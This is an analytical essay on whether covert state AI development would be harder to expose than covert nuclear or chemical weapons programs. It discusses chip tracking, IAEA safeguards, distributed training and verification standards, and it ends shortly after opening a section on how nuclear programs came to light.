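# Is covert AI development harder to expose than covert nuclear or chemical programs?

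## What a covert program is and what gives it away

A covert program is work that a state or group conceals from other states, whether or not a treaty forbids it. Since the Second World War, several states have hidden nuclear or chemical weapons programs, some for years, and governments and inspectors have learned a good deal about how to find them. Would a secret effort to build a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system be harder to expose than these weapons programs?

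How easily covert AI development can be exposed affects whether states will accept limits on AI at all. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Companies have already faced this problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause their training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused because, according to an essay in Lawfare, none could be confident that the others would follow. The AI company Anthropic has since said that a meaningful pause would require each laboratory to be able to verify that the others had stopped, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation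 of AI*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones and calls checking compliance a serious challenge.

Weak detection lets cheats escape. It also gives each state a reason to cheat in case the other already has, as Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The problem remains without a treaty, because a government that cannot see what a rival is doing tends to plan for the worst.

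### How a nuclear program works

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most of the labor goes into getting it. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly in centrifuges that spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. To make plutonium, a reactor irradiates uranium fuel, which turns part of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant separates the plutonium from the spent fuel. In both cases, engineers then convert the material to metal, build the device around it, and perhaps test it.

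The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear work around the world, measures the danger in "significant quantities". Its safeguards glossary defines one significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out (IAEA, 2022). That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment.

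*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains why these figures should not be read as the minimum for a weapon, though they often are. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA's threshold is partly a matter of budgets, since adopting the 4-kilogram figure would require about twice as many inspections, and its members would fight over the cost.

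A state can spread a covert program across several sites and hide only part of the work. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, a state first diverts spent fuel that it has reported, taking it from its reported use for a hidden one. It then reprocesses the fuel, without reporting this, at a declared site (a facility that inspectors know of). Finally, it turns the reprocessed material into metal at an undeclared site, one it has never reported.

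### How a chemical program works

A chemical program begins with precursors, the chemicals from which a plant makes a weapon agent. Many precursors are dual-use, meaning that makers of pesticides, plastics or medicines buy them too. The plant combines them in closed tanks called reactor vessels, which often need special linings or alloys to withstand corrosion. Workers then fill shells, bombs or warheads with the agent and put them into storage. No single scarce substance is as essential to a chemical program as fissile material is to a nuclear one, and much of the equipment used before the filling stage could belong to an ordinary chemical plant.

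### How an AI program works

An AI program needs computing power, or compute. The size of a training run, the long computation in which a model learns, is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion) to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed, a realistic rate for training, one chip would need about 800 years to complete a run of that size. Developers therefore link thousands of chips in a data center. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount.

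The chips need electricity, and they need cooling because they turn that electricity into heat. They don't all have to be in one place, because distributed training splits one training run across several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work as a single data center.

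An AI program also needs people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a leading model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). The experiments also use compute, often long before the main training run starts. The finished model is a file of numbers. Running it to get outputs is called inference, which continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

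### The traces each step leaves

A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, power use, purchases, emissions or hiring. Each column of the table covers one kind of program, from its first purchases to the use of what it makes.

| Step | Nuclear | Chemical | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting inputs | Uranium mining or imports; orders for centrifuge parts | Orders for precursors | Orders for AI chips; customs and payment records |
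| Building the site | Enrichment halls, reactors, shielded reprocessing plants | Corrosion-resistant vessels, air filters, waste treatment | Large halls, cooling units, power lines |
| Staffing | Recruitment of nuclear engineers, metallurgists, explosives experts | Recruitment of process chemists; protective gear | Recruitment of AI researchers and engineers |
| Making the product | Reactor heat; uranium or plutonium particles; gases from reprocessing | Chemical residues in waste, soil or air | Heavy power use and waste heat during experiments and the training run |
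| Assembly | Metalworking; trials with conventional explosives | Filling lines; guarded bunkers | No separate step |
| Testing | Shock waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion | Trials on a weapons range | Evaluations on the same chips |
| Keeping or using it | Warhead stores, missile units | Stores of filled munitions | Power use from inference; effects of the model's work |

An outside government can look for most of the traces in the AI column without permission. Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, data on electricity use, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records, since a data center needs many specialized components besides its chips.

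Some signatures are stronger evidence than others. Plutonium particles at a site whose owner has reported no plutonium are very hard to explain away, while a large electricity bill is easy to explain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which inspectors used a neutron detector to tell one type of missile from another. Trained experts on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard, but no comparable instrument shows that an AI system is dangerous. Observers can use a site's power consumption to estimate how many FLOP it performs, but Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Outside observers can therefore judge an AI site's size much more easily than its purpose.

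### Suspicion, evidence and proof

"Exposed" can mean several things, and arguments about covert programs often switch between meanings. An analyst who notices cooling equipment on a building that no company admits to owning has a suspicion. That is enough to justify more satellite passes or a question to the government concerned, but years can pass without anyone acting on it.

Convincing other governments usually takes several kinds of information that agree. The IAEA checks for such agreement in its yearly evaluation of each state. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the agency compares what the state has reported with what inspectors have found, and compares both with everything else it can get, from news reports to information that other states volunteer. A false declaration has to be consistent with all of this information to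 go undetected.

A government may be certain that a covert program exists before the public sees proof, because intelligence services often cannot publish their best evidence without revealing how they got it. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in September 2007, for example, but the United States did not present its evidence publicly until the following April.

For the purpose of stopping a program, it is exposed when outsiders have evidence good enough to act on. How strong the evidence must be depends on the action. A request for an inspection can rest on little more than suspicion, while sanctions need the agreement of partners, and a military strike should require much stronger evidence.

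### Missed programs, false alarms and time

Detection can fail by missing a real program or by raising a false alarm. A missed program may give a rival a decisive weapon. A false alarm wastes inspections, damages relations, and can even lead to war. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

For material that a state has declared, the IAEA generally sets the chance of a false alarm at around 1 percent and reduces the chance of a miss by inspecting more. It calculates the number of items to check as n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items in store, D is the number a cheat would have to tamper with to obtain the amount in question, and β is the chance of a miss that inspectors will accept. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kilograms has to empty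 four of them. An inspector who checks 16 containers has about an even chance of opening at least one of those four, and would have to check 44 for a 90 percent chance.

Detection is harder when violators are rare, because even an accurate screening method can flag more innocent sites than guilty ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 large data centers, one of which hides a forbidden project, and a screening method flags a guilty site 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 1 percent of the time. The method will probably flag the guilty site, along with about ten innocent ones. Investigators would then need access to the sites or an informant to tell them apart.

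Evidence must also arrive in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are reliable and also early, meaning that they appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The detection window is the period in which a covert project can be exposed before it reaches its goal. The IAEA has estimated part of this window for nuclear material. A state with everything else ready would need about 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, one to three months if the material is still in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months if it starts from low-enriched uranium. The IAEA uses these estimates to determine how often inspectors must visit. There are no agreed estimates like these for AI, and it is not clear whether the window should close at the end of the training run or only once the model has done something useful for its owner.

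### Two kinds of nuclear verification

Writers on AI like to cite two nuclear precedents, and Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that these writers move freely between them.

The IAEA's safeguards system uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections to check whether civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. States report how much material they have and where, and inspectors measure it, verify the layout of the buildings and monitor them. The IAEA also looks for unreported material and sites. Baker notes that it relies for this on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies.

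The other is arms control, in which states check each other's weapons or weapon tests under negotiated rules. It has no standard form. Under some treaties the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to count each other's weapons. Under others they also reported the numbers and locations of their weapons and let the other side's inspectors in to check. An international network of some 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear tests by listening for explosions and sampling the air, without anyone having to enter the suspect country.

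The difference matters for AI because full safeguards cover states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, only offer the IAEA a list of facilities from which it may choose some to inspect. So the most thorough nuclear inspection system has never bound the two countries that lead in AI. A rule against certain training runs in commercial data centers would give inspectors a task much like the IAEA's, whereas a pact in which the United States and China each held back their own strongest projects would be arms control between rivals. Either would need terms that an inspector can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. Panda writes that the main obstacles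 to strong nuclear verification have been political, so technical means may not be the hardest part for AI either.

A state that has signed no inspection agreement does not have to admit inspectors. Outsiders can then rely only on satellites and other methods that need no consent, which arms controllers call national technical means, along with purchase records and whatever insiders choose to tell them.

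## The case that covert AI would be harder to expose

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states this view most bluntly. It argues that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons need facilities that leave physical traces, whereas AI development happens in software and is "fundamentally unverifiable". It adds that anyone who holds a trained model can copy it instantly, and that training runs can take place covertly. But this last claim assumes the very point in dispute. A better argument would be based on how much each of the physical things an AI program needs would reveal.

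This case combines arguments from writers with different purposes, few of whom would defend every step. Some want an international agreement on AI, and others would drop the nuclear comparison altogether. The argument is that an AI program needs chips, which ordinary companies buy in bulk, whereas a nuclear program needs fissile material, which inspectors count by the kilogram. The chips can sit in ordinary-looking buildings, and if outsiders find them, the owner can offer an innocent explanation. Much of the research takes a small team and few chips, and the computing needed for a given result keeps falling. A successful AI program also produces no explosion for outsiders to detect.

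### Materials and tests

Monitors have long treated the production of fissile material as both a constraint on nuclear weapons programs and a warning sign of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University write in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has "no equivalent excludable input". An input is excludable if its suppliers can keep others from getting it. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier. But they doubt that this will last, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China despite tight controls, and Chinese companies may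 in time learn to make their own.

This argument is about denying a rival something, which is different from exposing a secret program, because some things are hard to restrict but easy to notice. The link to exposure is presumably that where nobody controls the supply, nobody keeps complete accounts of it, so no gap in the accounts reveals that someone has taken a share for secret use. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, according to work by Sastry and colleagues cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review.

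The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, by the defense analyst Iskander Rehman, states the claim about tests most clearly. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters when a state first deploys a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field. Even in 1949, some senior American officials refused to believe the result until they saw other intelligence that supported it, and a rival's AI breakthrough would probably give them much less evidence. However, the filters detected a program that had already succeeded, so an equivalent for AI would provide only late confirmation, which is less useful than an early warning to anyone hoping to stop the work.

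### Sites too small to find

Scher and Thiergart consider a wealthy state that secretly breaks an agreement to limit training runs. If such a run needed 100,000 H100 chips in one place, monitors could concentrate on very large sites, which they would probably find. Distributed training might let the state use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each instead. Each site would need about 6 megawatts (MW) of power, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers using more than 10 MW at about 500 worldwide, so hundreds of ordinary data centers would be larger than a covert site. Scher and Thiergart conclude that power use is unlikely to be a useful way of finding these sites, and they don't expect cooling equipment to be decisive either.

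At the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, the 5,000 H100s at a 6 MW site could do the computing needed to train one of 2024's most powerful systems in roughly two months. All 20 sites together could do ten times as much computing in a month, if splitting the work among them didn't slow it down.

Spreading training across many small, distant sites would add some cost, though how much was uncertain when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Google had already trained versions of its Gemini model across several data centers, but over its own fast network. Training across many small, distant sites had mostly been limited to academic experiments. Scher and Thiergart expect it to become practical, and they note that a 30 percent higher bill, for example, would hardly deter a government set on cheating.

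Scher and Thiergart therefore want monitors to put more effort into tracking chips than data centers. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI, so an inspector who visited every medium-sized site would find no AI chips at most of them, and some would be running classified government networks. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would restrict, and they are comparatively easy to follow from the factory onward because fewer than 20 fabrication plants matter for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would also watch data center construction, but they expect to learn less from it.

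They think a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". If monitors can account for nearly all chips, small sites are of little use to a cheating state, because it has almost no hidden chips to put in them. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that controls on chips leak, small sites become a serious problem. So for a large training run, the claim about buildings holds only if the claim about materials is also true.

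### Innocent uses and moving thresholds

Even if outsiders find the chips, they still have to work out what the chips are for. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) imagines the United States watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Arnold is criticizing a proposal under which the United States and China would deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. Under that arrangement, a mistake about the purpose of some chips could start a war.

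Arnold also thinks that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm or a new model design can matter as much. He gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials and many AI developers in January 2025 with what it achieved for its cost. DeepSeek surprised them even though it was a known company that released its models openly, which is reason to worry that outsiders could misjudge a laboratory that hides its work.

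Better algorithms also undermine any fixed compute threshold. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as they are now, but the Peace Research Center Prague warns in a policy brief that a "significant quantity" of compute will always keep changing (PRCP, 2024). If the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, monitors who planned to watch only the largest sites will have to keep adding smaller ones.

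### Research with few chips

The most careful version of the argument is about research rather than large training runs. Aaron Scher makes it in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has no interest in making verification look hopeless. He builds on a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and certain kinds of research. Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because progress would continue through better algorithms and data.

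Scher uses "restricted research" to mean research that such an agreement would ban. Most of it is work that makes the most advanced AI systems more capable, perhaps including the design of better AI chips. Some of it, such as work on decentralized training, would make the agreement harder to verify. He leaves the exact boundary open. The possible violators he considers range from a government running a secret equivalent of the Manhattan Project to a rogue academic.

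He compares AI research with weapons programs when considering how intelligence agencies might search for projects they know nothing about. He writes that AI research "appears more difficult to detect" than the covert weapons programs of the past, because chips and data centers are its only input with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. He infers this from what the research requires, not from a comparison of how actual programs were discovered.

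The claim about few chips depends on a count by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original publications to estimate how much computation each one's experiments took. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Scher puts the equivalent limit on total computation at around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about four days. At the rate in Scher and Thiergart's example, those eight chips would draw about as much power as nine American homes. Scher calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable". He knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world, though he says he has not analyzed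 the question.

Barnett acknowledges that his count covers only successful, published experiments. It leaves out failures, earlier work that an idea built on, much of the later testing at larger scale, and anything closed laboratories have kept secret. The amount of hardware used for these innovations was also roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s, which is still small compared with a large training run but many more than eight. However, researchers with few chips would have a strong incentive to use them more sparingly than those in the sample did.

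A covert AI project would also be harder to detect through its staff if it needed fewer people. Scher estimates that there are at most tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough to monitor. But he expects AI systems to take over much of the research, perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need only compute, and copies of an AI system are considerably harder to find than human experts. However, governments could monitor AI systems more intensively than people, with fewer legal and moral objections.

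Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to address it. He is uncertain how easy verification would be, but does not conclude that it would fail.

### Large runs and small experiments

The argument is much stronger for small-scale research than for large training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes monitoring of training compute as "moderately transparent" because data centers and their power sources are visible. A machine with eight chips in an office is not visible in this way. The table applies each claim to both cases.

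| Claim | Secret large training run | Secret research with few chips |
|---|---|---|
| No uniquely controlled material | Holds only if a state can obtain many thousands of chips unnoticed | Holds easily; a handful of chips could escape almost any count |
| No distinctive building | Holds only if training works across many small sites | Holds; no special building is necessary |
| Hardware with innocent uses | Holds | Holds |
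| Small teams | Doubtful, since someone has to build and run the sites | Plausible, and more so as AI takes over the research |
| Falling compute requirement | Holds for a given level of capability, over time | Doubtful; the compute behind new innovations has been rising |
| No test explosion | Holds | Holds |

Small experiments, however, produce only ideas and code, and a state that wants a powerful AI system must eventually train one. Scher reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers at the frontier need bigger trials, which are easier to detect. They could run these trials on chips that inspectors already monitor, but the inspectors could then review the code for unfamiliar methods. They could instead use secret chips, but the project would then face all the difficulties of a large secret training run.

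### What would have to be true

The argument requires only that a covert AI program give outsiders fewer chances to detect it. Suppose a nuclear program leaves five kinds of trace, and each has a one in four chance of exposing it in time. If the chances are independent, the program stays hidden with a probability of 0.75^5, or about 24 percent. An AI program without the traces from fissile material and testing would leave three, and the probability would rise to 0.75^3, or about 42 percent. Real traces are not independent, since a state that is careful about its purchases is probably careful about its staff too, but the example shows why the claims are more persuasive together than separately.

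A state that wants to hide a large training run still needs several things to go right. It has to gather many thousands of chips, or keep them out of a count, without outsiders noticing that any are missing. Training has to work across sites small enough to escape attention, and the people who build and run those sites have to keep quiet. The state must then get what it wants from the finished system before others recognize what the system is.

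A research project can do without most of this if its ideas work without large trials, or if efficiency improves so much that the decisive training run fits on the few chips a state can hide.

Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that the extra traces left by nuclear and chemical programs actually led to their exposure. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, even though it involved fissile material. If weapons programs have often escaped notice for years, covert AI development could lack several of these traces and still be no harder to expose in practice.

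## The case that it would be no harder, and the case that it depends

Some writers who worry about superintelligence think a national project to build it would be at least as conspicuous as a nuclear weapons program because of its size. They argue that a state trying to build it first needs a vast number of chips that only a few firms can make, as much electricity as a town or city uses, and skilled researchers whose work rivals already follow.

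### A project too large to hide

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to superintelligence modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They call such a project "incredibly difficult to reliably keep secret". They grant for the sake of argument that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would then have reason to attack before the project finished. Hiding its progress would let the United States avoid this danger, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that it could, because China can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activities. China could also use spies. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, and tighter security would be expensive and might put off the best scientists.

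Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents. In 100 days, these could perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP, many thousands of times what the leading models of 2024 took to train. At the rate of power use in Scher and Thiergart's example, 27 million H100s would draw about 32 gigawatts, the output of roughly thirty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true figure would be lower, but even a tenth of 32 gigawatts would take about three reactors.

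The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, applies the same reasoning to a treaty. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would start with the giant data centers that hold most chips, and would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. They would then move the chips to licensed sites open to the other side's auditors. A covert project would have only the chips the search missed, which the AI Futures Project estimates at 1.5 percent of those in existence. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. He also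 thinks that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That might discourage cheating, but it has little bearing on whether anyone would notice it.

Much of this tracing depends on the treaty, and the scenario gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Without a treaty, the suppliers' records help the United States more than China. Washington can ask Nvidia who bought its chips, which Beijing has no power to do, but Nvidia's records do not cover the chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves.

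Katzke and Futerman's claim does not depend on a treaty, but in a footnote they limit it to AI development as they knew it in 2024, when a leading project needed the very largest data centers. They accept that control would become harder if states learn to train across scattered sites, or if better algorithms make the decisive training runs much smaller. Scher and Thiergart, who think a state could hide 20 small sites, would agree with that footnote, and differ from Katzke and Futerman mainly over how soon its condition will stop holding.

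Even a visible project may have an innocent explanation. Katzke and Futerman respond with a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who hold that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would look unlike most civilian AI work and nothing else would depend on it until it succeeded. The first reason is doubtful, because leading companies already train ever larger general-purpose models to sell, and a superintelligence project could pass for one of these commercial projects.

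The argument from size shows convincingly that other governments would notice the buildings of a very large project, but not that they would recognize the project in time. Katzke and Futerman also do not compare the argument with the record of actual bomb programs, which anyone who claims that covert AI development is no harder to expose has to do.

### How sure a state has to be

Katzke and Futerman also argue that detection need not be very good. They favor the view of Allan Krass, a writer on nuclear verification, that verification is at most a tool for states that already see the arms race as futile and dangerous. Wan, Miars and colleagues, by contrast, write in *Trust but Quantify* (2026) that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance.

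They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

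Taken literally, this means a state could believe its rival was almost certainly cheating and still do better not to race. Real governments are unlikely to behave like that, and the result comes almost entirely from the score of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman keep that score low because they think a winner could lose control of its superintelligence, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled that system.

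A government that does not share those fears might score a secret win at 12. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, and only the risk of exposure can deter cheating. If a cheat who is exposed in time scores 1, because the rival starts racing too, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 2/11, or about 18 percent. If a secret win is worth 100, that threshold rises to about 91 percent. How good detection must be therefore depends heavily on what governments think superintelligence would do for them, which satellites cannot observe.

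### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Other writers doubt that the comparison with nuclear programs has a single answer. The analogy is popular, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from it. But some specialists in nuclear policy are tired of it. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe problems with the analogy in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In a later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), they discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can and cannot teach about governing a very different technology. They consider governing AI at home harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

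Domestic rules can make covert AI development easier to expose. A government that makes its companies report large training runs and protects employees who speak up creates records and witnesses that foreign inspectors could later use. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

Panda and his co-author James McKeon do think that nuclear experience offers useful guidance on verification. Among other things, they advise against worst-case thinking. The more harm a technology could do, they write, the harder it is for a government to dismiss the worst cases, which is why American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. An example from AI is NIPP (2026), in which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, claims that Beijing favors AI arms control because it "intends to cheat",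 and cites Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's in the Cold War. Those precedents are a fair reason to insist on checks. But an analyst who starts out certain that a rival is cheating will take a clean inspection as a sign of skilled concealment, so no evidence could convince that analyst that a covert program doesn't exist, whether it is for AI or nuclear weapons.

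Panda and McKeon also warn that definitions are "really annoying (and critical)". The IAEA's core purpose is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, and it has defined both "timely" and "significant" numerically. Suppose two states ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. If a company trains a model with nine-tenths of that, stops for a week, and then resumes training the same model, whether it has broken the rule depends on how the agreement defines a single run. If another company uses several permitted models to write the training data for a new one, it is unclear whether their computing counts toward the new model's total. Until the parties settle such cases, nobody can say what counts as a covert violation or how hard one would be to expose.

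### Good enough, in time

Arms controllers have long argued that verification does not need to provide certainty to be effective. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, gave the best-known version of this argument in 1988, when the Senate was considering the INF Treaty. He said, in substance, that verification is effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side any benefit. Under this standard, small violations may go undetected, and significant ones may be detected late as long as there is still time to act.

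Some current nuclear proposals use the same standard. Russia has suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and opposes intrusive inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* therefore proposes relying on satellites and other remote sensing to catch a significant build-up above the agreed limits. This approach would miss a single hidden warhead. Not everyone accepts this trade-off. Gleason (2024) reports that many American policymakers are deeply skeptical that an agreement on space weapons could be effectively verified.

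A dispute from early 1963 shows how much the standard leaves to judgment. According to Daley, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some doubtful cases would need on-site inspections, and inspectors might also be spies. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each number was a "political judgment" about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

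As a hypothetical example, suppose that seismographs recorded 50 tremors of uncertain cause a year on Soviet territory, and that inspectors chose at random which ones to investigate.

| Secret tests | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections a year | With 7 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 6% | 14% |
| Five tests in one year | 28% | 55% |
| Five tests a year for three years | 62% | 91% |

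Real inspectors would do better than this because they would go to the most suspicious tremors first. Even so, seven inspections would be poor at catching a single test but quite good at catching a testing program. To choose between three and seven inspections, a government had to decide how many secret tests would give the other side a real advantage, and how soon, which it could not learn from seismology.

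The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections. An AI agreement could similarly limit very large training runs but not small experiments. Scher's undetectable cluster of eight chips would then matter only if its results could shift the balance of power before anyone had time to respond.

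Daley doubts that an AI treaty could tolerate as many undetected violations as nuclear treaties did. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. When each side could already destroy the other, a few hidden missiles changed little. If a lead in AI could turn into a lasting monopoly, a single missed project might be decisive, and the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring. He therefore borrows the methods of arms control without assuming that its strategic logic applies to AI.

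### Assurance and secrets

Daley works through a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive some of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when it found discrepancies.

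Records good enough to show what a data center is doing may also reveal how its owner trains models. Daley takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's weaknesses. He thinks the problem reinforces itself with AI, because better analysis of the records makes violations easier to find but also lets the inspecting side infer more secrets. States will then want to hand over less, which leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents of the deal can cite that doubt to demand more access.

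How serious this is depends on what inspectors need to know. Katzke and Futerman observe that satellites can watch the construction of huge data centers without revealing anything rivals could not already see, so detecting size alone doesn't require giving up secrets. The conflict arises when inspectors want to know what the chips are for. An essay in Lawfare describes a partial solution using cryptography, in which one state could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result was correct without showing the data. That could ease the conflict at declared sites but not at undeclared ones, because a proof about what some chips did reveals nothing about chips that nobody has reported.

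### Where the views part

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that a state could build a gigantic new data center unseen, or that outsiders could find every machine with eight chips. The disagreements lie between those extremes, and evidence could settle most of them:

- How did outsiders actually find past nuclear and chemical programs, and how many years did it take them? If most came to light late, through luck or a defector, AI has a low bar to clear.
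- Could monitors account for AI chips well enough to notice that enough for a forbidden training run had gone missing? Horowitz and Kahn expect controls on chips to leak, while the AI Futures Project expects to trace nearly all of them.
- Can analysts pick out a hidden data center from the outside as reliably as an enrichment plant, and does that still work when the owner splits it into small sites?
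- Can inspectors at a known data center tell forbidden training from permitted work without learning the owner's secrets?
- How many people does a covert AI project need, and will that number fall sharply as AI takes over the research?
- Would a successful model give itself away if its owner never released it?
- How much time would pass between the first sign that outsiders could detect and the point at which a response came too late?
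- Is the computing needed for a dangerous system falling faster than monitors can extend their search to smaller sites?

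## How covert nuclear programs came to light

American intelligence noticed every known foreign nuclear weapons program relatively early and well before it produced a bomb, according to *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. But Baker found that the IAEA's older inspection system repeatedly missed states that were building secret nuclear sites. Both findings can be true, because an intelligence service may learn that a government wants a bomb years before it learns where the work is happening, and inspectors who check only reported material may learn neither.

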